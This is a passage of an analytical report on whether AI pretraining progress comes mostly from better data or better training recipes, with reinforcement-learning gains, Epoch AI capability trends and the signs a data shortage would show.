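OpenAI's figures don't show why its loss fell. A public experiment gives some idea of how much of the progress in pretraining has come from data, at least in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and differ in model design and in how training adjusts the parameters. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to select pages expected to improve a model.

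They then trained models with combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10^19 operations per model. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice, because loss would have been a poor way to compare models trained on such different text.

At the largest size, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0. The improvement in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding the effect of the dataset to the effect of the recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

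If the gains multiply, they come to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Data alone accounts for a factor of about 1.5 a year and recipes for 1.24. Data therefore provided about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply.

This supports the optimistic side because nearly all of the gain from data must have come from better text rather than more text. A compute-optimal run of 10^19 operations needs only about 5.8 billion tokens, so even the 2019 dataset was large enough to train on without repetition. Developers got twelve times as much out of their computation by extracting, filtering and selecting web pages more carefully. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up this work by trying different datasets and measuring the results.

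The exhaustion argument also takes a new form if data has been the main source of progress. Progress is then vulnerable to anything that stops data from improving, and developers can't keep finding better selections from a fixed collection of pages. Patel and Han say that the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data turned out to be of limited use. They see no particular reason to expect that limit, but they didn't test for it.

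The result may not apply to leading models, which are trained with far more computation. Training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a small model by current standards, took about 400,000 times as many operations as the largest run in the experiment. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less at that scale, because a large model has the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good pages. A developer who filtered very strictly would also have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Large models therefore depend more on the volume of text than the experiment suggests, which makes them more vulnerable to a shortage.

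Improvements in model design probably matter more at large scale than they did in the experiment. Patel and Han think the main benefit of these improvements was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping the runs from breaking down or running out of memory. More generally, some new methods help little or not at all in small runs but a lot in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). An experiment limited to 10^19 operations would miss much of the value of such methods, so the true split between data and models for a leading developer could be very different from 12.0 to 3.7.

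### Gains from later training

Users care about what the finished model can do, and lowering pretraining loss is only one way to improve that. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, compared with about 6 for models without reasoning training.

OpenAI's models make it possible to roughly separate the two sources of progress. The scores below are from Epoch AI, and the description of loss combines accounts from Don't Worry About the Vase and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

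| Model | Release | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | Close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | Lower |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | About the same as GPT-4o's |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | Close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | About the same as GPT-4.5's |

In early 2025, OpenAI released two successors to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was a larger model with a lower pretraining loss and no reasoning training, and it gained 9 points. o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but much more reinforcement learning, and it gained 18. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but their scores are 21 points apart. OpenAI changed other parts of the later training too, so the comparisons are imperfect, but they leave little doubt that a model can improve a great deal while its pretraining loss stays about the same.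 Techkoll reports that Kaplan also found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability scores and hardly changed the loss.

A halt in pretraining progress would therefore slow overall progress without stopping it. As a rough illustration, suppose pretraining contributes 6 of the current 14 points a year and the two sources simply add up. If pretraining stopped improving, models would still gain 8 points a year, more than they did before reasoning training. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because reinforcement learning worked better on models with a lower pretraining loss in the chess and coding experiments described earlier.

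### How general the speed-up is

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures. The first was the Capabilities Index. The second was METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The third was an index of mathematics tests. The fourth came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no other tools.

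The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the following six months. For the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning training and one for models with it. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, so progress there was steady.

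None of the four measures showed a slowdown. The study was better suited to detecting a speedup, since five of its eight curves could only bend upwards. But two of the others allowed the pace to drop, and neither showed a drop.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated elsewhere. WeirdML is consistent with this warning, because developers haven't focused much training on problems of its kind. However, it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. A shortage of human text would probably most harm models' knowledge of obscure subjects and recent events, which these measures hardly test.

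The speed-up also came at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions), by a pseudonymous blogger, notes that the faster trend after mid-2024 was at first almost entirely OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026.

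Some observers attribute this second speed-up to coding agents, which now help to develop new models. nostalgebraist suggests that it may instead be the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier, now reaching Anthropic. Each company would then get this boost only once, so there would be less reason to expect another. The fast progress since 2024 would also be little evidence about whether pretraining data is becoming scarce, because most of it would have come from reinforcement learning.

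### Why capability scores did not jump in 2026

Capability scores did not rise faster in 2026, although one would expect them to if pretraining had improved seven times faster. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, when the loss barely changed, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose by 15.5 points a year. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, it rose by 13.5 points a year. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that progress slowed.

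METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working through a problem. The capability tests let a model write as much as it needs, so a model that uses these tokens better can score higher even if its pretraining loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly through better use of output tokens at some times and mainly through better pretraining at others, while their overall capability rose at a fairly steady pace.

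The explanation is plausible for 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. For 2026, it implies that the gains from longer reasoning slowed just as pretraining sped up, which would be an unlikely coincidence. METR presents it only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its full reports.

A simpler possibility is that the fall in loss overstates how much OpenAI's pretraining improved in general, for the reasons already given about its test. Timing may also play a part, because Epoch AI's published trend uses data from September 1 and includes no GPT-6 models, so it misses the later part of the steep fall. GPT-5.5 had only returned to the level of GPT-4.5, whereas GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's.

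In the same data, the lack of a new record in mid-2026 is weak evidence of a slowdown. No model released between June 9 and August 13 beat the record set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By then that record was 2 points below the trend line, which is well within the normal scatter, and an earlier record had stood for 104 days.

### What a data limit would look like

The scaling law shows more exactly what to look for. A developer might start with the 70-billion-parameter model from the start of this report, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, and increase computation fivefold each year. With plenty of new text, the developer would increase model size and the amount of text by a factor of 2.24 each per year. If the supply of text is fixed and the developer doesn't repeat it, all the extra computation would go into a larger model.

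| Year | Fall in loss with enough new text | Fall in loss with no new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

The improvements shrink in both columns, so a flattening curve isn't enough to show that text has run out. They shrink faster without new text, but the difference in the first year is only about a tenth, too small to notice in the noisy published records. By the fourth year, the improvement without new text is about 40 percent of what it would have been with it. Repeating text or adding synthetic data would make the difference smaller.

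The decline in loss doesn't speed up in either column, whereas OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026. Under this law, that can happen only if computation grows faster or if better methods or data change the constants. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computation each model used, which would be much more informative about data than a plot against time. If the newest models' losses were above the line that smaller models followed, something other than computation would be holding them back, and a shortage of text would be an obvious possible cause. Such a shortage would not yet be affecting them if their losses were on or below the line.

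Comparing losses on different kinds of text would also help show whether a data shortage is the cause. If human writing were running short, loss should level off first in areas where models can't easily produce a substitute, such as recent news or languages with little text online, while loss on code kept falling. Similar flattening at several companies at about the same time would be stronger evidence than a pause at one, since they all depend on much the same public text.

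The published record shows no such pattern. OpenAI's flat years come closest, but GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's curve both suggest other causes. This is strong evidence against the claim that developers had used up their data by 2024, but much weaker evidence against Epoch AI's forecast, which put the likely date for using the whole stock in 2027 or 2028 and so didn't predict a slowdown by 2026.
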